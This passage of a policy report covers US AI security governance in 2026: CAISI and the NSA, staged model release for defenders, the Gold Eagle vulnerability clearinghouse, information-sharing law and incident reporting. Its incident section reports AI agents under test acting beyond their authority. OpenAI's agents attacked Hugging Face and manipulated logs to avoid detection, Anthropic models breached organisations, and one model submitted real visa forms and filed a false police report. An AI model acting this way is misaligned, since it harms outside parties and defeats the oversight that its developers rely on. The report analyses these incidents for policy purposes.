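The NSA's new role led to a dispute about CAISI's role. The Commerce Department removed the May 2026 announcement about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed the executive order. The report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, also said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had later told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect.

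The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said CAISI was still testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's power. The White House replied that many agencies were working closely together on the president's AI policy.

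The halt does not appear to have been complete or permanent. NIST's page for the renamed center lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. In November, NIST also published draft guidance on measuring uplift. That same month, however, the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking since August why reports on some AI systems had stopped. The restriction may have applied mainly to American models, but the government has not explained it.

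CAISI publishes little, so its influence is hard to judge. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the June restrictions on foreign access, but that the results had little effect on the decision. The safety reports for those models and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some that it did not make public, though it would not be surprising if AISI, which has more than three times as many staff, had found more.

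Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff have also begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings that would embarrass the industry. Others hope that closer ties will bring the unit more attention and money. Both could happen, and published results would make it easier to tell. CAISI and the NSA are at least working together on some things. In October they and CISA published the voluntary practices for AI agents that exceed their instructions, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

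### American testers first

In September 2026 Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK's AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint, which relayed the report, quotes an official as saying that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partner countries. A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the request had been made, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

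Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1, and said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and AISI's head told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models.

A short American head start makes some sense because each additional organisation with access to a model that can find flaws in widely used software could leak the model or its findings. But AISI has experienced testers and publishes much of the evidence on what American models can do. Making it wait gives it less time to find weaknesses before release. The two governments could instead test at the same time and agree on how to protect the results.

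On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision, letting American developers again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The rule for other countries is less clear. Two days later, Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments among the questions that the unpublished framework left open.

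## Early access for defenders and the repair of software flaws

When testing shows that a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, the developer can use staged release, giving the model first to organisations that maintain or protect important systems, such as makers of operating systems, cloud providers and banks. They use it to search their own software and fix what they find. Everyone else gets the model later, when attackers should have fewer flaws left to exploit.

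Defenders' head start is temporary because other developers, including those of open-weight models, catch up within months. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says most assessments suggest that China either already has similar models or will have them in just under a year. Attackers are also already using AI tools to find flaws. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes a case reported by Amazon's security researchers in which a China-linked operator's AI agents spent nearly a day failing to break into university servers, then found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in an open-source medical imaging program.

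### Project Glasswing and OpenAI's restricted access

Under Project Glasswing, its version of staged release, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, but that developers had so far fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws it found.

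Some partners then repaired flaws quickly. Mozilla said that one release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. But Mozilla has its own security engineers, controls the code and can update most copies of Firefox automatically, so its speed is weak evidence of what a hospital could manage.

Through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that began in February 2026, OpenAI verifies the identities of security professionals and gives approved ones models that refuse fewer requests for security work. According to CSIS, one of these models, GPT-5.5-Cyber, could find flaws similar to those that Mythos found and use them in attacks. CSIS adds that the companies meant their previews partly to demonstrate the models' benefits to defenders, so the previews served as marketing as well as protection.

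### Trusted partners under the executive order

Under section 3(b)(iii) of Executive Order 14409, developers can work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access to a covered frontier model. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order does not specify who qualifies as a trusted partner, or who decides if the developer and the government disagree. It also sets no minimum period between the partners' access and general release, so a developer could follow the framework and still give its partners only a week.

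The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for early access based on an organisation's function. These might include whether many others depend on the applicant's software, and whether the applicant has the staff to repair flaws and can keep the model secure. At present, a maker of hospital software that doesn't get access cannot tell whether it failed a security requirement or lacked contacts in Washington.

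Without criteria for early access, large firms have an advantage because AI companies and officials already know them. There is a good case for including many of them, since thousands of small customers benefit without doing anything when a cloud provider repairs a flaw. But early access is commercially valuable. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes what happened with Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that became public in 2014. A handful of companies had received early notice and advertised that they were already safe, while the groups that distribute the Linux operating system were unprepared. The number of people who depend on an organisation's repairs would be a better test than its size. By that test, a few volunteers who maintain a widely used piece of open-source software might come before a large bank.

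### How the federal clearinghouse works

Section 2(d) of the order created the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the White House named Gold Eagle. Suppose a bank's AI agent finds a flaw in an open-source component that water companies also use. The clearinghouse is meant to handle the flaw in five steps.

1. Coordinate scanning. Participants share what they are searching, so that ten of them don't examine the same component while nobody looks at others.
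2. Validate the flaw. A software tool takes in the bank's report, removes duplicates and helps check that the flaw is real. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reports that meet CISA's requirements then open a case in VINCE, an existing platform for handling flaws before they become public.
3. Rank it. Automated tools and analysts judge how urgent it is compared with other reports.
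4. Produce a patch. The component's maintainers normally write the repair, and engineers from industry and government can help.
5. Distribute the patch. The bank, the water companies and other users learn that a repair exists and how to install it.

Participation is voluntary, and the clearinghouse coordinates repairs but cannot order a company to make one (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

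Experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted the first two steps most. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said researchers around the world would keep scanning whatever they wanted, and that coordinating federal agencies' own scanning was a more realistic aim. Dan Lorenc, head of the security company Chainguard, thought the worry about validation was a bit outdated, because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from false AI reports. That may be true of the best teams, but a survey in Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) for mid-November found that nearly half of security teams at organisations with at least 5,000 employees close or postpone some findings without fully verifying them, because they lack time.

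The experts were more hopeful about ranking flaws and distributing fixes. The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, so it can tell a developer which of 50 flaws to repair first. It can also tell a water company how to reduce the danger if no patch will work on its equipment.

### Who runs Gold Eagle and what it has handled

The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, 12 days after the order's deadline, and CISA launched the software tool a month later. Treasury leads the clearinghouse, with CISA and the Defense Department. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE, and its CERT Coordination Center handles the cases.

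Moussouris objects that Treasury is not responsible for coordinating repairs and lacks the relationships with researchers and software makers that CISA and the CERT center have built over decades. CISA also has standing legal authority to receive reports of flaws in critical infrastructure, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. Treasury does know the large banks, which were among the first users of Mythos. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, would restaff CISA instead of creating something new. He also thinks private companies are already doing the work well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard each started a coordination project in 2026.

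The clearinghouse has no new money of its own. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT center lacks funding for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months for review. If that happened, finding flaws faster would mostly add to the backlog of unreviewed reports.

Gold Eagle is operating, but the public cannot tell how well. At the launch, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and ranking flaws. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House declined to name the participating companies. No count of flaws received, confirmed or repaired appears to be public, though publishing these counts would help attackers very little. The most useful figure would be the median time from report to installed patch, if the government also recorded how long repairs took before the clearinghouse existed.

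Sean Cairncross, who presented Gold Eagle as National Cyber Director, lost that post in November. Clayton, who already leads the federal AI task force, is filling in until the Senate votes on Trump's nominee, Kirsten Davies, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026).

### The danger of storing unrepaired flaws together

A database of serious, unrepaired flaws is close to a list of ways into American networks. Moussouris asks why an attacker would break into more than a thousand software projects and companies when one system holds all their flaws. The danger grows if analysts fall behind, because each flaw then stays in the database longer.

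In November 2026 a Treasury bureau that fights financial crime took systems offline after a breach and did not disclose what the attackers might have seen (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*). The breach won't encourage companies to tell Treasury about flaws in their software, though it was not a breach of Gold Eagle, whose cases sit on a platform that Carnegie Mellon runs. Details of flaws can also leak by accident. Hackaday reports that in October someone sent details of several Linux flaws to a public mailing list instead of the private security one. AI can now turn such details into a working attack within hours.

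Companies may also worry about how the government will use their reports. CSIS notes that US intelligence agencies have sometimes kept unknown flaws secret for their own spying. The NSA helps Treasury with the clearinghouse, and in late July the administration had still not explained how it would keep submissions confidential, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). A written promise to pass every flaw to the software's maker by a fixed date would address part of this concern. The clearinghouse could also store less, for example by leaving working attack code with the people who found the flaw. The legal protections for sharing such data come from the 2015 information-sharing law.

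### CISA's deadlines for federal agencies

CISA can order federal civilian agencies, but not private companies, to install patches. On 10 June 2026 it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which replaced two older directives and ranks flaws by risk. Inside Privacy reports that CISA linked the change to AI, which is increasing the number of known flaws and leaving less time to fix them.

Agencies must repair the most dangerous flaws within three days. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) describes these as flaws in exposed systems that attackers already exploit, can exploit automatically and can use to take full control. Agencies have 14 or 60 days to repair other flaws and can leave the least risky until the next scheduled upgrade, according to VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*.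 They had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting these deadlines.

Letting minor flaws wait is sensible, because an agency that treats every flaw as urgent will be slow to fix the dangerous ones. But even three days can be too long. The security firm Mandiant reported in March that attacks began, on average, seven days before a patch was available. An agency that installed such a patch three days after its release would have been exposed for about ten days. CISA encourages states, cities and infrastructure operators to adopt the same deadlines, but they aren't required to.

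### Why a head start may not reach a rural hospital

A head start protects an organisation only if it installs the patches in time. In a hypothetical case, partners get a new model on day 0 and the public gets it on day 90. A partner finds a serious flaw on day 10, and the software's maker publishes a patch on day 40. Attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw is, so from day 41 some of them can exploit it on unpatched systems with older tools.

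| Operator | Installs the patch | Days exposed to users of the new model | Days exposed to attackers who study the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Day 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Large bank | Day 60 | 0 | 19 |
| Rural hospital | Day 110 | 20 | 69 |
| Water utility | Day 160 | 70 | 119 |

Postponing the public release by 30 days would protect the hospital from users of the new model and reduce the utility's exposure to them from 70 days to 40, but it would not protect either from attackers who study the patch. Installing the patch 30 days sooner would give both the same protection from users of the new model, and 30 fewer days of exposure to attackers who study the patch. Faster installation is therefore worth more than an equally long delay in release, though it is probably harder to achieve.

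Delays this long are realistic. The November Help Net Security review cites a survey by the European Union's cybersecurity agency in which 45% of IT service providers, whose business is managing computers, took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems.

A rural hospital may have only one or two people to maintain all its computers. They may not know that a scanner contains a faulty component, and the scanner's maker may have to approve any change. A small water utility may depend on the contractor who installed its control system 15 years ago, and that version of the system may never get a patch. Access to a frontier model would help either organization find more flaws, but it would still need time, money and people to repair them.

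Temporary protection can help while a system's owner prepares a patch. In November, OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo, a free tool that blocks the specific behaviour a flaw depends on. It needs no restart, so it suits systems that must run continuously, but it works only on Linux.

### Pilots for hospitals and utilities

Section 2(c) of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", but provides no money. The Office of the National Cyber Director has announced a water-security pilot in Texas in which companies volunteer their services. The pilot also has no significant budget.

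Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act (H.R. 10519) on 21 September 2026, after a series of attacks on water facilities. The bill would authorise $100 million for a CISA pilot from 2027 to 2031. Infrastructure operators could apply for free use of frontier models and for technical help with testing and repairs (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). Small, rural, public and nonprofit operators would have priority. The technical help may matter more than the models, for the reasons above.

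Congress would have to appropriate the pilot's money separately, at $20 million a year for five years. If the annual amount were split equally among the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, with nothing left for hospitals or power companies, each system would get about $400 a year. The pilot could therefore test whether the idea works, but not protect the whole sector.

Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced a different House bill with the same name, the AI Cyber Defense Act, on 22 October. According to MeriTalk, it would have NIST convene AI companies and infrastructure operators to write voluntary standards for using AI in cyber defence, and develop others to protect American models from being copied. It would not create an access pilot. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends unless it passes them first.

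### CISA's staff and budget

Much of this work depends on CISA, which lost roughly 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce, after Trump returned to office, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The White House now says CISA has added more than 200 people in critical roles, expects more than 400 others in the coming months and has waived its hiring limits. If they all arrive, the agency will have replaced about 60% of its losses. In September some 250 recruits were still waiting for security clearances. New staff also need time to rebuild their predecessors' relationships with utilities and software makers. The BRIDGE AI Act, a House Republican bill, would let CISA bring in AI specialists from universities, companies and national laboratories.

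Senate appropriators propose about $2.68 billion for CISA in fiscal year 2027. MeriTalk puts this at $77 million above the 2026 level, a rise of about 3%. The proposal includes more than $60 million for hiring and at least $5 million for AI-enabled security tests of civilian agencies. It also calls for a dedicated cybersecurity adviser in each state or territory, which in Texas would mean one adviser for thousands of water systems.

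## Sharing threat information and reporting incidents

An adviser who helps thousands of water systems needs to know which attacks to warn them about. An AI company may have that information because it saw someone use its model to plan an attack, or it may come from an intelligence agency or a water company in another state that the attackers have already hit. The obstacles to sharing it depend on who is sharing it and with whom.

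### From the government to AI companies

Intelligence agencies sometimes know which foreign groups want to steal or misuse a model, and how. A developer could use this threat intelligence to watch for particular accounts or patterns of requests. The main obstacle is classification. An agency can normally give classified intelligence only to someone with a security clearance and a need to know it. That person can't share it with uncleared colleagues, who may include the engineers needed to act on it. Sometimes an agency can leave out the classified part, as the NNSA did when it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs to look for in conversations about nuclear topics, but not weapon designs.

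National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed three days after Executive Order 14409, calls for broader cooperation. It gave the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to form partnerships with willing companies. According to the text in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), these may include:

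- threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies cannot do alone
- better protection for data centres, and technical support like that for defence contractors.

The purpose is to protect models from threats such as theft and copying, so intelligence about a terrorist who wants a model's help with a toxin fits less well, though the memorandum does not rule out sharing it. Vetting might catch a foreign agent on a company's staff, but vetted employees would still need clearances to read classified reports.

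The memorandum also directs national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can make exceptions of up to a year, and the memorandum lists threat intelligence sharing as a possible reason. Allowing an exception for this reason is sensible because a company remains a target for foreign spies even during a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

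### From AI companies to the government

A developer may learn that a user seems to be planning an attack, that a new model has done alarmingly well on a test, or that someone has broken into its systems. It can report the user to the FBI, and it can share the test result with CAISI if the two have an agreement. Each kind of report has its own obstacles.

Privacy is the main obstacle to reporting suspicious users. Federal law generally stops companies that carry or store the public's communications from voluntarily giving the contents to the government, except in cases such as an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. A user who announces an attack would fit that exception, but one who asks a string of ambiguous questions about a pathogen probably would not. The law dates from 1986, and how it applies to chatbots is unsettled. Even if it clearly allowed such reports, a company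 that reported every odd conversation would give the FBI the names of many harmless users, such as students and novelists.

Sharing test results can expose commercial secrets, such as what an unreleased product can do, and a candid account of a breach can become evidence against the company in a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation. Companies also have to trust the government to protect the information they share.

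### Between AI companies

If a company closes the account of someone seeking help with a weapon, that person can open an account with a competitor the same day. Companies can make this harder by telling each other about signs of organised misuse and new ways around safeguards. One channel is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to exchange safety information. Developers outside the forum, including many that publish open-weight models, do not automatically benefit.

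Antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree to do. Warning a rival about a hacking group is unlikely to break it, but agreeing to postpone both companies' products until they are safer might. Representative Bob Latta proposed an exemption in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. It would let companies exchange information about certain AI security risks in good faith and coordinate strategies to reduce those risks, including through delay. The exemption would remove a legal excuse for not sharing information, but it wouldn't give a company a commercial reason to tell its rivals how someone defeated its safeguards.

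### From federal agencies to states and cities

States and cities run or oversee many of the likely targets, such as water systems and public hospitals, and their police and ambulance crews are usually first at the scene of an attack. States and cities receive warnings through CISA, FBI field offices and fusion centers, where state, local and federal analysts work together. The nonprofit-run Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center also passes on cyber warnings. Its federal funding ended in September 2025, and it has since relied on membership fees.

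Classification also limits what cities can be told, since few city officials have security clearances. For small communities, a lack of money and staff is probably a bigger obstacle. A town with no security specialist can do little with a list of suspicious internet addresses, but it could act on an instruction to disconnect a specific control panel. The Congressional Research Service finds it unclear how CISA will pay for the extra help that Executive Order 14409 requires it to give state and local authorities.

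Local reports also matter to federal agencies. After attacks on water systems in several states in 2026, Tatyana Bolton of the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, said shared information lets the government spot large campaigns and warn other potential victims, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

### The 2015 information-sharing law

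The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these obstacles for cyber threats. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a server that attackers use, and "defensive measures", such as a rule that blocks it. Companies may choose to share both kinds of information with the government and with each other. The main protections are as follows.

- Lawsuits: nobody can successfully sue a company for sharing this information or monitoring its own network, if it follows the law's procedures.
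- Antitrust: competitors can exchange the information without breaking antitrust law.
- Confidentiality: the information is exempt from public records requests, and sharing it does not waive legal privilege.
- Regulation: agencies generally cannot use the information to take enforcement action against the company that shared it.
- Other laws: the act overrides conflicting state and federal rules. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* gives the example of defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

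A company that shares data about a break-in is protected from lawsuits over sharing it, but its customers might still sue over the poor security that let the intruder in.

*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026) credits CISA 2015 with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecommunications networks. The FBI praised the cooperation, and officials shared information with 80 other countries. Brown's firm advises companies on such matters, and it is hard to know how much companies would have shared without the law.

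### Two lapses and three short extensions

Congress gave the law a ten-year life, which ended during the 2025 budget dispute. Since then it has lived on short extensions.

- 30 September 2025: the law expires, and a government shutdown begins the next day.
- 12 November 2025: the bill that ends the shutdown revives it until 30 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Approves Short Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025).
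- 3 February 2026: after a second lapse of a few days, Trump signs an extension to 30 September that also applies retroactively to the earlier gap.
- September 2026: Congress extends it to 11 December.

Accounts differ on how much harm the lapses did. Cybersecurity Dive reported in November 2025 that officials, executives and experts were alarmed and thought the government might be receiving less information. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs said some organisations had paused their sharing programmes entirely, according to *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026). But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* says the effect on sharing appears to have been limited. Both accounts could be true if cautious companies stopped sharing and the largest contributors continued. Repeated short extensions may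 do more lasting damage than the lapses, because a company has less reason to build a sharing system if its legal protection might expire in three months.

The Treasury-led vulnerability clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, also relies on the law. According to Federal News Network, industry associations told House leaders in July that the administration considered the programme fundamentally at risk without the law.

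The main obstacle to a long renewal is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He insists that it include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill would extend the law through 2035, add a definition of AI, and require the government to be able to share threat indicators in real time. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations support it.

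In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to start debating its own defence bill, which was not enough to proceed. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that on 3 December Majority Leader John Thune began the process for a Senate vote on a combined bill that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. Government funding and the information-sharing law both expire on 11 December. Negotiators were still arguing about money for the war with Iran, an unrelated dispute that could decide whether the law's ten-year extension passes.

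### Whether the law covers biological threats and misuse of models

On a natural reading, the law does not cover most information about biological misuse. It defines a cybersecurity threat as something that may harm an information system or the data on it. Someone who asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen is not threatening an information system, so the record of the conversation is not a cyber threat indicator. The same would apply to a suspicious order for synthetic DNA.

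Once the government has received cyber threat indicators, the law lets agencies use them to prevent a specific threat of death, including the use of a weapon of mass destruction. This provision does not give companies a protected way to report suspicious questions about pathogens.

Cyber misuse of a model is more likely to qualify. If an attacker uses an AI agent to break into a hospital, the malicious code and server addresses are ordinary threat indicators, just as they would be in an attack without AI. A trick that bypasses a model's safeguards is harder to classify. It might count if it helps someone attack a computer system, but one that only gets chemistry advice probably would not.

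Protection from lawsuits over information sent to the government also generally depends on using the Department of Homeland Security's system. In October, three agencies published voluntary practices for control incidents, which include sending details of incidents and near-misses to CAISI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA. Neither is part of that department, so a developer that follows the practices may not be fully protected.

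### How long it took to report the 2026 incidents

Several times in 2026, AI agents that companies were testing entered or interfered with outside systems without instruction or authorisation. These cases exposed long delays in detecting and reporting incidents, although they did not involve people misusing the models.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim knew | When the public knew |
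|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July, with fuller reports on 26 August |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July |
| An Anthropic model submits visa applications to the State Department | May and August | Late September | By 9 October | By 9 October |

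The dates in the first row come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage, and those in the second from Anadolu Agency. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026) reports that the agents had manipulated log files, which probably made them harder to detect. If Hugging Face had sent traces of the attack to every large developer on the day it noticed, OpenAI might have recognised them sooner. The 2015 law protects that kind of sharing.

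In the visa case, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form online and submitted that instead (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed one incomplete application in May and 19 in August. The State Department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic found the problem in late September, along with other incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police about a killing (RMF24, *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*).

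Roughly four months passed before the first application was discovered, and the public report followed less than three weeks later. A rule requiring companies to report a known incident within three days would have saved about two weeks. Better monitoring might have saved months and prevented the 19 applications in August.

A deadline could have made more difference in other such incidents. CNA says AI companies often disclosed them weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. In early August, Meta became the third large developer to disclose a breach during safety testing, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

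### The federal reporting protocol

When these incidents began, the government had no dedicated process for them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials showed companies the final version of the unpublished framework for covered frontier models in early August, and that it contained no process for public incident reporting. Officials did not let anyone photograph the document, so companies have partly had to rely on memory.

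After the visa case, the federal AI task force said that companies must report incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called this a national security duty, not an option, and added that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the task force did not say how it would check compliance or what penalties it might impose, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. A week later, the three agencies published their practices, which describe reporting to CAISI and the NSA as voluntary. The conflicting descriptions could leave developers unsure whether they have to report.

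Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, is designing the reporting process. On 12 November he described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, but the task force has not published a protocol. At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the companies that signed the Accord agreed on dates for audits and internal controls. CNA's account of the meeting gives no date for the protocol.

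The protocol will have to define an incident. The October practices refer to "significant" uninstructed actions, and people could disagree about whether 20 incomplete visa forms are significant. If the threshold is too low, officials will have to read reports of minor errors, such as an agent opening the wrong file, but they may miss early signs of a serious failure if it is too high. The protocol also needs to specify who tells the victim, since a report to the Pentagon does not help a police department that is investigating a killing that did not happen.

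CAISI would be well suited to study the reports if it had more staff and could publish its findings. Unless someone publishes the lessons, or at least shares them with other developers, each company may have to learn only from its own accidents.

### The ROOT CAUSE Act

A bill from Representative Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and co-sponsored by Representative Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. According to ExecutiveGov, the board would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, to find their causes and recommend ways to prevent more. It could begin an investigation only if a majority of its members voted for one under published criteria.

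The board would have no regulatory or enforcement power, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. This resembles the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes but leaves the rules to other agencies. The arrangement encourages witnesses to be frank. It works in aviation partly because investigators can demand records and because the Federal Aviation Administration can turn their recommendations into rules. No regulator has similar authority over AI developers, so a company could ignore the new board's advice.

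Placing the board inside CISA also creates a conflict of interest, because the board would sometimes have to investigate whether CISA had warned people in time. Still, a statute would make the board harder to abolish. The Department of Homeland Security's earlier Cyber Safety Review Board was based on an executive order, and the department dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Salt Typhoon. Luttrell's bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it.

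Some House members have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents through its members' contacts in industry and government, according to Lau and colleagues. The caucus may inform Congress quickly, but it depends on what those contacts choose to tell it.

### Mandatory or voluntary reporting

Ten House members from both parties argued in September that voluntary self-reporting was not enough to protect critical infrastructure, banks and public systems, Camden reports. The FRONTIER Act and some state laws contain reporting requirements. Opponents fear that mandatory reporting, and especially penalties, would make companies less candid. Doc McConnell of the security firm Finite State told Alger that the United States had bet on voluntary sharing, while the European Union has strict reporting rules, and that voluntary sharing needs stable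 legal protection to work.

Whether penalties discourage candour depends on what they punish. A company that considered only its own costs would report an incident that it could hide if

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost if others discover the concealment

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million in lost business and legal fees. Hiding it would cost $50 million if it came out, which has a 20% chance of happening. The expected cost of hiding it is therefore $10 million, less than the cost of reporting it, so the company has a financial reason to keep quiet.

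| Invented policy | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | $20 million | $10 million | Silence |
| $25 million fine for the incident itself | $45 million | $15 million | Silence |
| $100 million fine for concealment | $20 million | $30 million | Reporting |
| Legal protection that saves a reporting company $15 million | $5 million | $10 million | Reporting |

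Critics are right that fining a company for an incident discourages it from reporting, because a company that reports is certain to pay the fine, while one that stays quiet will probably escape it. Fining companies for concealing incidents encourages reporting, as does legally protecting those that report.

The government's approach has changed. When Anthropic reported the visa applications, the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, publicly demanded "immediate and full transparency" from it. Victims deserve answers, but the demand might have led a competitor with a similar incident to conclude that it was safer to say nothing. By 12 November, task force officials were asking agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, according to a Bloomberg report that Shorouk News relayed. The officials thought existing policies might discourage companies from sharing important information.

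Accounts of that meeting differ on who would benefit. Bloomberg describes an effort to get AI companies to report, while CNA describes options for critical infrastructure operators. Relief is easier to justify for an attacked hospital than for the company whose AI agent attacked it. Agencies can promise restraint only in their own enforcement. Without legislation from Congress, they can't stop a victim from suing or a state attorney general from bringing a case.

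The task force's membership makes such promises harder to believe. Andrew Ferguson, one of its vice chairs, leads the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating the large AI companies. A developer might hesitate to send Michael a frank account of an accident if Ferguson could read it. Congress could solve this by limiting what regulators can do with incident reports, as it did for cyber threat indicators in 2015.

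Fines for concealing incidents might tempt a company to monitor its agents less closely, because it can't conceal an incident it hasn't noticed. A reporting duty would therefore need minimum standards for monitoring, which the October practices already describe in voluntary form.

Aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must notify investigators of accidents immediately, but a pilot who makes an unintentional mistake can send NASA a confidential report and usually avoid a penalty. A similar system for AI would require companies to report promptly when an agent enters someone else's system, and would protect companies that volunteer information about near-misses. This would probably produce more reports than either approach alone, although AI incidents are harder to define than plane crashes and easier to overlook.

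## What the government can compel under existing law

Companies voluntarily submit models for testing, share threat data and report most incidents. If a company refuses, officials must rely on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as directing wartime production, controlling exports of military value and keeping bomb designs secret. Some of these laws apply to AI fairly easily, but others apply only if read broadly, and few courts have considered such readings.

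### Obtaining information

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government direct private companies to meet national defence needs, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Under section 705, the government can also demand reports, records and testimony, and inspect a company's property, when it needs these to administer the act. The Commerce Department uses this power to survey defence suppliers.

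President Biden's Executive Order 14110 applied it to AI. Companies training the largest models had to tell Commerce about the training, how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how the model did in safety tests, including tests of whether it made biological weapons easier to acquire. Owners of large computing clusters had to report where these were and how powerful. Until Commerce set its own limits, the duty applied above these thresholds:

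- for most models, 10²⁶ calculations in training
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, 10²³ calculations
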